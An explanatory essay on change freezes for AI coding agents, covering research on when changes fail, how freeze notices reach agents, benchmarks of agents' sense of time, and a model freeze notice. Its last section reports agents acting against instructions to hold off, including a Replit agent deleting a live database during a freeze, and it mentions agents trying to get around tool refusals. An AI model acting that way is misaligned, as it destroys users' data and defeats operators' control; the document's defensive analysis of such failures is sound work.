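In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, reports that an automated upgrade of an outside software component passed the company's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer says the company is strengthening its safeguards and its ability to roll changes back. It is also scheduling automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns each service. This last measure is a rule about time, and it is a simple way to ensure that somebody who knows the service is there.

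Netflix also still uses calendar rules. In *Netflix's Quiet Period*, Ranganathan describes an automated system that restricts changes over holidays, during major live sports events and when the company's cloud provider has an outage. He compares it to the racing rule against trying anything new on race day. One benefit is that engineers can no longer get a change through by insisting it is critical. This would matter more with agents, which can write a convincing justification for every change in the queue.

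Holidays and sports events also expose a gap in the invented table, which covers repair but not how much harm a fault would do. On Christmas Day a website could be healthy, with a responder at work and a change that takes five minutes to undo, yet a five-minute fault might do more harm than an hour-long one in February. To account for this, the company would have to add a list of important days, which would be a calendar rule again.

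However, a calendar rule is clear only if the freeze notice specifies the dates and the systems covered. The Ministry of Justice complains that freezes often have vague or extended end dates and spread to any system connected to the one at risk. An agent may therefore know that it is 25 December but not whether the freeze covers the service it is about to change.

### Pausing the agents as well as the releases

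The backlog argument depends on agents continuing to produce changes during a freeze, but a company could tell them to stop. Junction Panel recommends giving agents narrower jobs during a freeze, such as fixing one failing test instead of tidying up the whole checkout process. If the invented company cut its agents' output to twenty changes a day, it would have the same five-day queue as a company whose staff went on holiday, and it would have no queue if it paused them entirely. The agents could still investigate old faults or test changes already waiting, since neither job adds changes to the queue.

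This works less well if the requests pile up instead. People come back with ten days' worth of ideas, and agents may be able to turn them into 600 changes within a day or two. A limit on daily releases would control that surge, whatever its cause. If the invented company normally released 60 changes a day and set the limit at 70, it could clear only 10 changes a day from the backlog, so all 600 would take 60 days. It would need to release security fixes first and discard changes that nobody wanted any more.

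## Whether the hour or the date predicts failed changes

Researchers have tested some of the claims that defenders and critics of time rules make about when changes fail. Most of the data concern the hour at which a programmer wrote a change, which is relevant to fatigue and haste. There is very little data on whether failures last longer at night than during the day, although the case for holding agents to office hours depends mainly on this difference.

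### Commits after midnight

Each commit a programmer saves carries an author, a short message and a timestamp. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) examined 222,332 commits to the core of the Linux operating system and 31,098 to PostgreSQL, a database. Their extended study, *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, repeats those totals in its introduction, but its results cover 263,780 Linux commits, 32,499 PostgreSQL commits and 10,835 commits to the Xorg server, which handles screen display.

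Nobody labels a commit as faulty when it goes in, so the researchers worked backwards from repairs. They searched for commits whose message contained "fix" and listed the lines each one changed. They then used "git blame", a command that shows which earlier commit last altered a line, and counted that earlier commit as buggy. Suppose Bob writes a line at 1am that accepts numbers up to 128, when it should stop at 127. Months later Alice corrects the line and writes "I fixed a bug!" Git blame traces the line she corrected to Bob's commit, so the researchers count a buggy commit at 1am.

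| Project | Buggy, all hours | Buggy, midnight to 4am | Buggy, 8am to noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

In each project, commits made in the small hours were 30% to 34% more likely to need fixing than commits made in the morning. These differences are too large to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of hours compared.

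These effects are still small compared with that of a slow repair. In the earlier invented example, raising the chance of failure by a third would increase the expected cost of a daytime change from $100 to about $133, whereas an eight-hour wait increased it to $1,600.

Commits made at night were buggier among both junior and senior Linux developers, so the pattern was not just a result of who was working. Junior developers committed more than senior ones between midnight and 2am, and less between 8am and 4pm. Experience made a larger difference than the time of day. About 30% of commits were buggy among developers with less than two years on the project, compared with about 21% among the rest. The 2011 paper also reports that Linux developers who worked almost entirely between 8am and 4pm on weekdays were more likely to produce bugs.

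Eyolfson and colleagues decline to speculate about the cause. Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues offer a possible one in *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018). They compare the midnight result with data from a company where the worst hour was 8pm, and suggest that both hours may mark the end of a stint of work, when a developer wants to be done and commits too early. An employee might reach that point at 8pm, while a volunteer who started after dinner might reach it at 2am. Neither study tested this idea, but it matters for agents, which also have long sessions.

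The 8pm result is weak evidence. It comes from *Why software repositories are not used for defect-insertion circumstance analysis more often* (Prechelt and Pepper, 2014). Prechelt and Pepper spent four person-months on 11 years of records from a small software company. They concluded that results of this kind were too unreliable for the company to act on, and that it was hard even to tell how unreliable they were.

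### How far to trust the tracing

Eyolfson and colleagues checked the first step of their method, which identifies bug fixes, by reading 200 commits from each project. Of the commits identified as fixes, 87% in Linux, 86% in PostgreSQL and 75% in Xorg were fixes. The method found between 64% and 73% of the fixes in the samples. The researchers did not systematically check the second step, which uses "git blame" to identify the commit that introduced each bug.

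That step is the less reliable one. Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues traced a set of bugs by hand and ran four versions of the method on them. True positives never exceeded 63%. Some of the bugs had not been introduced by any change to the source code, so the method had no change to find. Pepper's thesis on 45,000 commits to a commercial content-management system, *Analyse von Defekten in einem großen Softwaresystem durch die Auswertung von Versionsverwaltungssystemen*, also found serious shortcomings in the method's basic assumptions.

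If such errors are equally common at every hour, they make the difference between night and morning look smaller but don't create one. The midnight pattern is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The pattern also concerns bugs rather than failed releases. The average Linux bug in the study lasted 1.38 years before someone fixed it, and the average PostgreSQL bug lasted 3.07 years. A fault left unfixed that long has rarely taken a service down. Some of the "bugs" weren't mistakes, because developers also write "fix" when they adapt correct code to a new requirement.

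The timestamps also don't show when a change went live. For Linux and Xorg, they record when the author saved the commit on their own computer, before the project accepted it and users installed it. For PostgreSQL, they record when one of 34 authorised people added the change to the central copy, usually after somebody else had written it and the community had reviewed it. Any effect of tiredness on late PostgreSQL commits may therefore come more from the approver than from the author.

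A change window restricts when engineers release code, but not when they write it. An engineer who writes code at 1am and releases it at 10am complies with the window, but the delay doesn't improve the code. Eyolfson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers double-check late-night work or ask someone to review it. Companies with hourly releases, such as Honeycomb, release code sooner after it is written, so the commit data are more relevant to them.

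### The case against Fridays

Some research supports the belief that Friday changes are worse. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) traced fixes in Eclipse, a programming tool, and Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, using bug reports instead of the word "fix" to identify them. In Eclipse, 12.2% of Friday's changes later needed fixing, compared with 11.4% over the whole week. In Mozilla, the figures were 46.2% and 41.5%.

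The Eclipse difference is small, and Thursday's rate was 12.1%. More than half of Friday's excess comes from the type of work done that day. Eclipse developers made more repairs on Fridays than on any other day, and a repair was almost three times as likely as other changes to need a further repair. If repairs had made up the same share of changes on Friday as over the whole week, Friday's rate would have been about 11.7%. Repairs don't explain the larger Mozilla difference. But the percentages count each altered file separately, and some commits touched hundreds of files, so a few large, faulty Friday commits could have raised the figure considerably.

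Later studies point to other days. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu's 2026 analysis for the venture capital firm Pebblebed, re-examined Linux using the "Fixes:" tag, which developers now often add to name the commit at fault. The tag is more reliable than guessing from "git blame". According to Pebblebed, only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry the tag, but these still provided 125,183 records. The rate was 9.15% on Fridays and 9.14% on Mondays.

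| Project and study | Day with fewer bugs | Day with more bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse, Śliwerski and colleagues | Tuesday | Friday |
| Mozilla, Śliwerski and colleagues | Sunday | Friday |
| Linux, Eyolfson and colleagues | Sunday | Monday |
| PostgreSQL, Eyolfson and colleagues | Tuesday | Sunday |
| Xorg, Eyolfson and colleagues | None | None |
| Linux, Qu | Sunday | Saturday |

Sunday is the safest day for changes in Linux and the riskiest in PostgreSQL. A company that wanted to restrict changes on its riskiest weekday would have to look for that day in its own records, and might not find one. Wikimedia's ban on Friday deployments protects responders' weekends whether or not Friday changes fail more often.

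Qu also reports the rate by hour, which peaked at 32% at 5am and fell to 5.1% at 11am. These hours are in UTC, so 5am is midnight in New York in winter, 10:30am in Delhi and 1pm in Beijing. Qu attributes the peak to late-night coding in the Americas or early mornings in Europe, but a busy morning in India could produce the same figures. Eyolfson and colleagues avoided this problem by using local time, and where old records gave only UTC, they worked out where the contributors lived.

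### How long failures last when people are away

Little published evidence compares how quickly organisations detect and repair failed changes at night, at weekends or on holidays. The half-hour and eight-hour waits in the earlier example are plausible but invented. Companies could calculate real ones from their incident records, which normally show when each failure began and ended. The FCA collected average incident durations from 23 firms and used them to score the firms, but it did not compare day and night.

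Daytime repairs may be slower than the example assumed. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), a study of hundreds of severe incidents at a cloud service with hundreds of millions of users, reports that many last a long time because existing practices fail to detect and contain them quickly. If a failure takes three hours to repair by day and eight at night, the agent's night changes lead to less than three times as much repair time as its daytime changes, compared with sixteen times in the example.

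There is better evidence that reviewers are scarce at weekends. In *Abnormal Working Hours*, Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017) counted comments on proposed changes to Firefox, which mostly come from people submitting or reviewing code. A weekend day had about 24% as many comments as a weekday. The figure was 12% for Firefox OS, a phone system that Mozilla was building with mostly professional staff. Firefox's own figure had been almost 49% before 2011, when the project moved from roughly yearly releases to one every six weeks. The drop coincided with more frequent releases, but Mozilla was also paying more of its contributors by then.

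Qu found that bugs from weekend commits to Linux lasted 2.87 years on average, compared with 1.97 years for weekday ones, and suggests that fewer reviewers were around to catch them. A lack of reviewers may explain why a bug got through, but it's harder to show that it made the bug last longer, because a bug that lasts two years goes unfixed through about five hundred working days. Weekend contributors may instead work on parts of Linux that fewer people watch. Bugs in the software for one type of vehicle network lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with about 1.4 years for those in Intel's graphics software.

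Claes and colleagues cite medical research in which the odds of death were up to 44% higher on Fridays than on Mondays. Evidence on the cause is conflicting, and explanations range from sicker patients to less experienced staff. Software released at a weekend may similarly differ from software released on a Tuesday, so simply comparing the two would not isolate the effect of absent responders.

Qu also found that bugs fixed by their own author lasted 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years for bugs fixed by somebody else. Part of the gap may be because authors fix the easy bugs soon after writing them, but knowing the code presumably helps too. That supports Spotify's preference for the owning team's working hours, when people who know the code are on duty. For an agent's change, the person who knows the code best may be whoever reviewed it, if anyone did.

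Automatic detection can also slow down at night. An Amazon pipeline that waits for 3,000 good results before it continues would need half an hour at 100 requests a minute, but ten hours if traffic fell to five a minute. The pipeline could wait for fewer results at night, but it would then miss more rare faults.

### What the financial firms' records add

The best figures here on released changes are the FCA's from 2019, which divide changes by type. Firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which they considered high in risk or impact, and 3.8% of these led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The type of change therefore made more difference to failed releases than the hour made to buggy commits, though the two studies count different things. Participants in the regulator's workshops attributed the higher incident rate to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of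 splitting them up.

Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which provide a rough test of haste, led to a new incident. The FCA suggests that firms may take particular care with these changes, but also that an incident was often already open, in which case a further fault might not have counted as a new one. The figure doesn't support the idea that haste makes changes fail, but these two possible explanations mean it can't rule the idea out.

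The review is also relevant to the backlog that builds up during a freeze. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases scored better on a measure that combined how often changes caused incidents, how severe the incidents were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed. Most firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Those that released at least weekly also differed in other ways: 78% had mostly or fully automated their deployments, and 89% used microservices, small components that a team can replace separately. They also tended to have less old technology. Any of these differences could explain their better results.

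Firms that did more of their work under DevOps, in which developers also help run the software, had a slightly higher failure rate. The regulator drew no firm conclusion because the sample was small, but the result suggests that a company can't expect fewer failures just from adopting the methods that usually accompany frequent releases.

If the invented company released its 600 waiting changes in a few large batches, and this raised their failure rate by the ratio of the rate for major changes to the average rate, about 29 would fail instead of 12. But the FCA compared firms with one another, and did not follow any firm through a freeze or test what happens when small changes are released together. Pepper's thesis even found that commits with fewer altered lines were more prone to defects, while Śliwerski and colleagues found that faulty commits touched more files. Release size probably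 matters, but we can't tell from these figures how many extra failures a Christmas backlog would cause.

Meta's results come closer to a test of freezes, but they compare a strict winter freeze with a looser one and include no winter without restrictions. A company can estimate how much more harm a failure does on a busy date without a study of software. An online shop, for example, can use its sales records to estimate the cost of an hour's outage on Black Friday.

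### What could still vary for an agent

Almost all of this evidence predates companies' use of coding agents. Qu's data run to January 2026 but don't separate agents' commits from people's. Since agents don't tire, the midnight figures don't apply to them, but their working conditions may still change with the hour.

Session length is the most likely cause of any difference between day and night failure rates, since an agent can lose track of early instructions in a long session. Suppose that, at any hour, 1% of an agent's changes fail when they come from short sessions and 3% when they come from long ones. Suppose also that 80% of its daytime changes come from short sessions, while 80% of its night-time changes come from long ones because engineers hand over their largest jobs when they go home. Then 1.4% of changes fail by day and 2.6% at night. A company that compared failure rates only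 by time of day would conclude that night work nearly doubled the rate, and might move the long jobs to the daytime, where they would fail just as often. The end-of-stint explanation for people is similar, and in both cases the remedy would be to break up the work.

Changes may also get less review at night. Backups and other scheduled jobs often run then, and an agent that finds a database locked or a service stopped may mistake the routine pause for a fault and try to repair it.

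### An experiment that would settle it

A company could separate these causes by choosing release times at random. Its agents would finish and test each change as usual, and software would then assign the release to 10 a.m. or 2 a.m. The company would record whether the change failed, how long people took to notice and how long the repair took. Random assignment would spread long sessions and risky changes roughly evenly between the two groups. To learn whether the hour of writing also matters, the company would have to start the agents' tasks at random times too.

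The number of changes the company needs depends on the question. Suppose 2% of changes fail by day and 2.6% at night, about the same ratio as between morning and night in Linux. The company would need about 9,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At sixty changes a day, that would take almost eleven months, or longer if one misunderstanding by an agent caused several of the failures. The company could compare repair times much sooner, because the first month would produce about forty failures, enough to tell a typical wait of half an hour from one of eight hours.

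The experiment could be expensive. At the costs in the earlier example, 9,800 releases at night would lose about $14.7 million more than the same number by day. A company would do better to run it on services where outages cost little, and to exclude changes that nobody could undo.

Testing a freeze requires a different design because a freeze affects a whole service, not one change. A company with many similar services could choose half of them at random for a full December freeze and let the other half release all but their riskiest changes. It would need to count failures until the frozen services had cleared their backlog of changes, because failures postponed until January would otherwise be mistaken for failures the freeze had prevented.

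## How an agent learns that a freeze is in force

A company that freezes its systems has to put notice of the freeze in its agents' context windows. The table lists six ways to do this. A freeze is prompt-only if the agent reads about it but keeps the same permissions, and enforced if a tool refuses the change.

| Channel | Who writes it | When the agent reads it | If the freeze starts or ends mid-task |
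|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, who runs the agent | With every call to the model | The agent sees the old text until the harness sends a new version |
| User message | Whoever gives the agent its task | When it arrives, then as part of the session's history | Somebody has to send another message |
| Project or memory file | Developers, or the agent itself | Usually when a session starts | The agent may not read the edited file until its next session |
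| Ticket | The people who request and approve the change | When it opens the ticket | The agent misses the update unless it opens the ticket again |
| Calendar | Whoever manages changes | When it queries the calendar | The next query gives the right answer |
| Refusal from a tool | Whoever sets the tool's rules | When it attempts a change | The new rule applies to the next attempt |

A message is the quickest way to reach an agent that is already working, but it reaches only one session, so a company running thirty agents has to send thirty messages. A shared system prompt can cover all of them if the harness picks up the new version during a session.

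Project files hold standing instructions for everyone who works on the same code. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its coding agent, Codex, assembles these instructions once, at the start of each run. If a developer adds a freeze to the file at 6:00, an agent that started at 5:00 may never read it. Codex also uses only one file from the user's home directory and chooses AGENTS.override.md over AGENTS.md, so a freeze notice in the wrong file has no effect.

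Claude Code has a similar file, CLAUDE.md, and an "auto memory" of notes that the agent writes for itself. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session begins with a fresh context window, and that these files load at the start to carry knowledge over from earlier sessions. Anthropic says Claude treats them as context, "not enforced configuration". Most of this text reloads after compaction, according to Anthropic, but a freeze mentioned only in chat may be lost. *Claude Code Memory*, a user's notes on the product, says that a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder loads only when Claude reads files there, so an agent that deploys the payment service without opening the payments folder would miss a freeze notice stored in it.

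*When the Agent Says No* (2026) describes a two-week freeze that one developer introduced in April 2026 for a product called Warpthread. The freeze was meant to stop the product's builder from polishing the code instead of finding customers. The developer put a warning at the top of five SKILL.md files, which hold the agents' instructions for particular kinds of work. Agents asked to change the architecture or reorganise the code were to refuse, log the idea under "Ideas for Post-Freeze", and suggest something more useful, such as market research.

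This notice helpfully gives the agent something to do with a request it has refused. But an agent that does the same work without opening one of the five files never sees the warning. Somebody also has to remove all five warnings afterwards, or the agents have to work out for themselves that the two weeks are over. The developer doesn't report whether the agents complied.

A ticket or calendar keeps the freeze in one place, where people can correct it. Thread, which makes service-desk software for firms that run other companies' IT, gives instructions for an agent that compares each proposed change with the client's recorded freezes. If a change overlaps a freeze, the agent blocks it from being scheduled, posts a note citing the freeze and returns the request to the requester. This check happens at scheduling, so a company that declares a freeze on Thursday would also have to recheck changes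 already booked for Friday.

A refusal from a tool reaches even an agent that has read no notice, but only after the agent has done the work. The refusal should include the reason and the freeze's end date, since an agent that receives only "permission denied" might mistake the refusal for a fault and try to get around it.

### When the work changes hands

Agents often pass part of a task to a subagent, a separate instance of the model with its own context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that each subagent starts without the conversation's history or the skills already in use. If a user has told the main agent not to deploy tonight, a subagent learns this only if the main agent repeats it. A warning in a skill file, like Warpthread's, also doesn't reach the subagent unless it opens the same file.

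An enforced freeze can carry over to subagents more reliably. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. Developers can set their own subagents to skip CLAUDE.md, but *Claude Code Memory* notes that an organisation's managed policy, which administrators control, still loads. A company-wide freeze therefore belongs in the managed policy, while project files can hold freezes that affect only one project.

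Scheduled jobs are easier to forget. Suppose an engineer writes a prompt in November that tells an agent to install updates at 2 a.m. every night. On 19 December, during a freeze, the job starts a new session in which nobody has mentioned the freeze. The agent will find out only if the notice is in its system prompt or a file that loads automatically, if a tool blocks the update, or if the November prompt told it to check the freeze calendar first.

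An agent may also have to cancel a deployment it scheduled before the company declared the freeze. *Words to World* (2026) tested related skills in a simulated home, where agents had to run a device for a set time or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Code with the model Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and Codex did so on 8 with each of two OpenAI models. Fifteen household tasks are not enough to estimate a failure rate for deployments, but they are reason enough for a company to list pending jobs when a freeze begins instead of relying on agents to remember them.

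The end date of a freeze can also get lost in a handover. If the first agent writes only "deployments are frozen" in its notes, the next one may keep waiting after the freeze has ended. The notes should include the end date and the place where the company records any extension.

### Why a dated notice needs a clock

An agent that has read the freeze dates still has to know the current date and time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. The model does nothing between requests, so it can tell whether ten seconds or ten days have passed only from something in its context, such as a timestamp or the output of a clock tool.

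Products supply the time in different ways. Claude's web and mobile apps put the current date in the system prompt at the start of each conversation, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*. That prompt doesn't apply to the API, so companies that build their own agents through the API have to supply the date themselves. OpenClaw, a personal agent, adds the weekday and the time to each incoming message. Its system prompt contains only the time zone and tells the agent to run a tool when it needs the time, according to OpenClaw's *Date and time*. Leaving the time out keeps the prompt identical from one call to the next, so the system can reuse earlier processing.

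*Claude Code: Always-Current Date & Time Hook* (tommcfarlin, 2026) shares a script that adds the date and time to every message a user sends, because a session left open overnight otherwise contains no sign that hours have passed. The script doesn't help much when an agent works alone from five in the afternoon until two in the morning, because the agent receives no user messages and so no new timestamps from the script.

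Codex's developers have addressed this gap in stages. A change from February 2026, *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context*, gave the model the date and the machine's time zone, but not the hour. In June, the OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026), in *current time reminders impl for system clock (2/n)*, added reminders that the harness can insert just before it calls the model, with a fresh one after each compaction. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) explains that the reminders came with a clock tool that the model can call at any point. In late August, the feature was still in a test version and off by default. Codex spaces the reminders by model requests instead of minutes, so an agent that gets one every five requests could go hours without a reminder if it makes few requests.

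An agent can also have the wrong date. In August 2026 a developer reported, in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, that attaching OpenAI's web search tool added the date in UTC to the model's context. It was 10:40pm on Thursday 13 August in Bogotá, and the developer's system message gave the correct date, but the model answered that it was Friday. Stating the time zone and marking the local date as authoritative made no difference. If a notice said only that a freeze lasted until the end of Sunday, an agent in Bogotá with this fault would treat the freeze as over at 7pm on Sunday, five hours early.

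### A freeze that starts eight hours late

Suppose a company's managers in London declare a freeze from 18:00 on Friday 18 December 2026 to 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027. They leave out the time zone because it seems obvious. One of the company's agents runs on a machine set to Pacific time, eight hours behind London in winter. The agent compares the machine's clock with the notice and assumes that both use the same time zone.

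| | London time the managers meant | Clock on the agent's machine at that moment | London time when the agent applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze starts | 18:00, Friday 18 December | 10:00, Friday 18 December | 02:00, Saturday 19 December |
| Freeze ends | 09:00, Monday 4 January | 01:00, Monday 4 January | 17:00, Monday 4 January |

The agent keeps working for the first eight hours of the freeze. At five changes an hour, it could make forty changes on Friday night while the people on call believe nothing is changing. In January, it then stays idle for all of London's first working day.

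The mistake has a different effect on a machine set to Tokyo time, nine hours ahead of London. The agent would stop nine hours early, at nine on Friday morning, so it would get less work done but break nothing. It would also restart at midnight on Sunday, nine hours before anyone expected it to.

A UTC clock would give the right answer here only because London time matches UTC in winter. In June London is an hour ahead, so an agent that read "18:00" as UTC would start the freeze an hour late. An agent also needs the time as well as the date, because the freeze in the example begins partway through 18 December, between 09:00 and 11:00 on the machine's clock.

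Writing the UTC offset into the freeze notice makes the start and end times unambiguous. The start becomes 2026-12-18T18:00+00:00 and the end 2027-01-04T09:00+00:00. Ordinary software can compare these with any correctly set clock, so the agent doesn't have to convert anything.

### Whether agents notice that information is out of date

An agent that checks the freeze calendar on Thursday has to check it again before it deploys on Friday night. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) studies this kind of decision. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user asks a follow-up question after a short, medium or long gap. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it already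 had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which these judges clearly agreed.

Each of the 18 models' scores was the average of its accuracy on cases that needed a new tool call and its accuracy on cases that didn't, so guessing would give 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Many models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not a new call was needed. They also called tools more in longer conversations, which suggests that they estimated the age of information partly from the number of messages.

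In TicToc, adding a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some of the stronger reasoning models, and further training greatly improved several small models. A company should therefore have the harness query the calendar before every change, rather than write "remember that the freeze status may change" and leave the timing to the agent. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. TicToc tested only whether agents checked again, so it doesn't show whether they would obey what they found.

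*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines what agents do once they know the date. In one of its invented conversations, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the notes explain how to prepare. The user later returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The researchers kept the earlier text fixed and moved a simulated clock from before the appointment to 30 or 120 days after it. They collected 940 replies in Chinese from five models.

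When the question didn't include the date, four reasoning models called the clock in 157 of 168 replies, and a fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, called it in one of 42. But checking the clock often didn't change the advice. Of the 92 scorable replies that followed a clock call after the event had passed, 42 still treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 replies, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21.

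The researchers pooled 346 model replies to questions asked after the event, including some where the date was already in the prompt. In 116 of the 346, the written reasoning included the fact that the event had passed, but the answer still told the user to prepare for it.

The model made fewer mistakes when it was given more of the answer. In matched comparisons, putting the date in the user's question cut mistaken replies from 71 to 28 out of 118. Adding a note on whether the event had already passed cut them from 73 to zero out of 123.

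The worrying case is an agent that learns on Tuesday 15 December that a freeze begins on Friday, then resumes work on Sunday. It might check the clock, correctly note that it is Sunday, and still deploy as though the freeze had not begun. The obvious remedy is for software to compare the dates each time the agent resumes and insert "the freeze is in force" when that is true.

Su and colleagues also found that such a note can introduce a mistake. Of 189 replies that included one, 102 used words associated with a completed event, although the user might have missed the appointment. The word search also counted hedged mentions, so the number of unfounded assumptions is probably lower. An agent could similarly assume that a freeze ended on its original end date when the company has extended it. The software therefore has to check the current record instead of relying on the dates in the original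 announcement.

The study covers advice to a user, not actions on a live system, and nothing in the conversations forbade the models from doing anything. It didn't include any models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The difference between the two DeepSeek models suggests that a newer model may largely avoid the error, so a company should test the model it uses.

### Finishing before the freeze begins

At five o'clock on Friday, an agent may have to decide whether it can finish a database migration by six. AgentTime tests the skills this requires on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast how long a task would take, work on it for a stated period, and say afterwards how long they took.

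The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the model. Most were too high, which is the safer error because the agent would decline to start a job that would have finished before the freeze. But roughly a third of the forecasts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 weren't too high, so a company would still be wise to ban long jobs in the last few hours before a freeze.

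The agents differed much more when the researchers told them how long to work. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. Fable tended to overrun short requests and stop early on long ones. Access to a clock didn't prevent this. In one run with a 75-second request, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time.

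The agents were better at estimating how long they had already worked, as long as the session contained evidence of the time. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and similar clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and reached about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Short quiz questions caused much of the increase for Sol and Astra. When the agents could call a tool that reported elapsed time, their estimates were almost exact.

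Stopping early counted as a miss in these tests because the agents were instructed to work for the full period, but an agent that stops at half past five for a six o'clock freeze has done nothing wrong. The agents also weren't told that running late was forbidden. The results still suggest that "stop at six" is a poor safeguard by itself for an agent such as Fable, and that the harness should track the time.

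### Remembering a freeze announced on Monday

Companies often announce a freeze days in advance and then move it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents act on intentions when the time comes. Each agent chose everyday activities over a simulated week of 80 steps while keeping track of tasks such as taking medicine at 9 p.m. Some tasks carried over to another day, and the researchers rescheduled, changed or cancelled others. The agent had to ask to see the clock or new messages.

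The researchers tested eight models in eight set-ups and scored them on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and needless actions. The best set-up, in which the agent could switch on periodic reminders, averaged 65.1%. No set-up completed more than half of either the tasks carried over from an earlier day or the tasks that had changed. Automatic reminders every half hour produced the best result on changed tasks, 47.2%, but also led to far more needless actions than reminders the agent chose for itself. Agents did worst on tasks that depended on checking a source other than the clock, such as a message inbox.

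That last result is the most relevant to a freeze posted in a chat channel, since an agent can't be relied on to look there without a prompt. But PM-Bench tests whether models remember to do something, while a freeze requires an agent not to act, and the models it tested predate the current leading ones. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that in texts of about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), models could almost always recall a fact when asked but became much worse at acting on it unprompted. A company that checks its agent by asking "Is there a freeze?" may therefore get a correct "yes" from an agent that still fails to think of the freeze before deploying.

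### What a usable notice contains

Thread's instructions are a good model for the freeze notice. They require a list of what the freeze covers, any exemptions the client has stated, the name of the person who can approve exceptions, and explicit start and end dates instead of a phrase such as "tax season". Silence doesn't count as approval, and neither does a yes from anyone else. The agent may prepare the case for an exception but may not grant one. Emergency work isn't automatically exempt, and the person the client named must hear about it immediately.

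Every freeze record needs an end date, or a review date if the freeze is open-ended. When the end date passes, the agent asks someone to confirm that the freeze is over instead of deleting the record. If nobody has reviewed the records for more than six months, the agent must say so when it clears a change, rather than report only that no freeze exists.

For agents that make changes themselves, a notice should also cover the work they may continue and anything they have already started. The invented company's notice could read as follows.

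| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Start and end | 2026-12-18T18:00+00:00 to 2027-01-04T09:00+00:00 (London time) |
| Systems covered | The website, the payment service and the orders database |
| Actions forbidden | Deploying code, changing settings, altering or deleting data, and leaving a scheduled job to do any of these during the freeze |
| Exemptions | Critical security patches, and repairs that the engineer on call has requested for an open incident |
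| Who can lift it or allow an exception | The head of operations, in writing, on the change ticket |
| Still allowed | Reading logs, investigating old faults, and testing changes that are already waiting |
| Before every change | Check the freeze calendar, and treat the freeze as in force if the calendar is unavailable |
| Handing over work | Give the next agent this notice and a link to the calendar |
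| Work under way at the start | Start nothing after 16:00 on 18 December that may run past 18:00. If a change is still unfinished at 18:00, ask the engineer on call whether to complete it or undo it |

The last row matters because stopping at exactly 18:00 could leave a database migration half done, which may be worse than finishing it ten minutes late.

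## Two incidents in which an agent acted against an instruction to hold off

An agent that has read a freeze notice may still make changes. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue each published screenshots of an agent that acted after being told to wait. Lemkin's agent acted on a live database in July 2025, and Yue's acted on an email inbox in February 2026. The screenshots are good evidence of what the agents wrote but weak evidence of why they acted.

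### Lemkin's freeze

Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a community for people who start them. He was using Replit, a platform that supplies the agent, the database and the hosting, to try "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it in ordinary language. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes Fast Company's report, describes the project as a web app for a database of business contacts. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

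Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that by the eighth day Lemkin was struggling with an agent that overwrote code and made up data. He told it to stop making changes, a freeze unrelated to any holiday. In later messages, transcribed in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent also cited a line in replit.md, a project file, that forbade more changes "without explicit permission". The phrase "code and action freeze" comes from a question Lemkin asked the agent after the deletion. The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what the freeze covered.

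The freeze can't have covered every change. Lemkin wrote in a post on Friday 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, and that the agent had then deleted the live database. The agent therefore had to distinguish changes he had approved from changes he hadn't, which is harder than making none. According to the post, the deletion happened on Thursday 17 July, although many accounts date it to the 18th.

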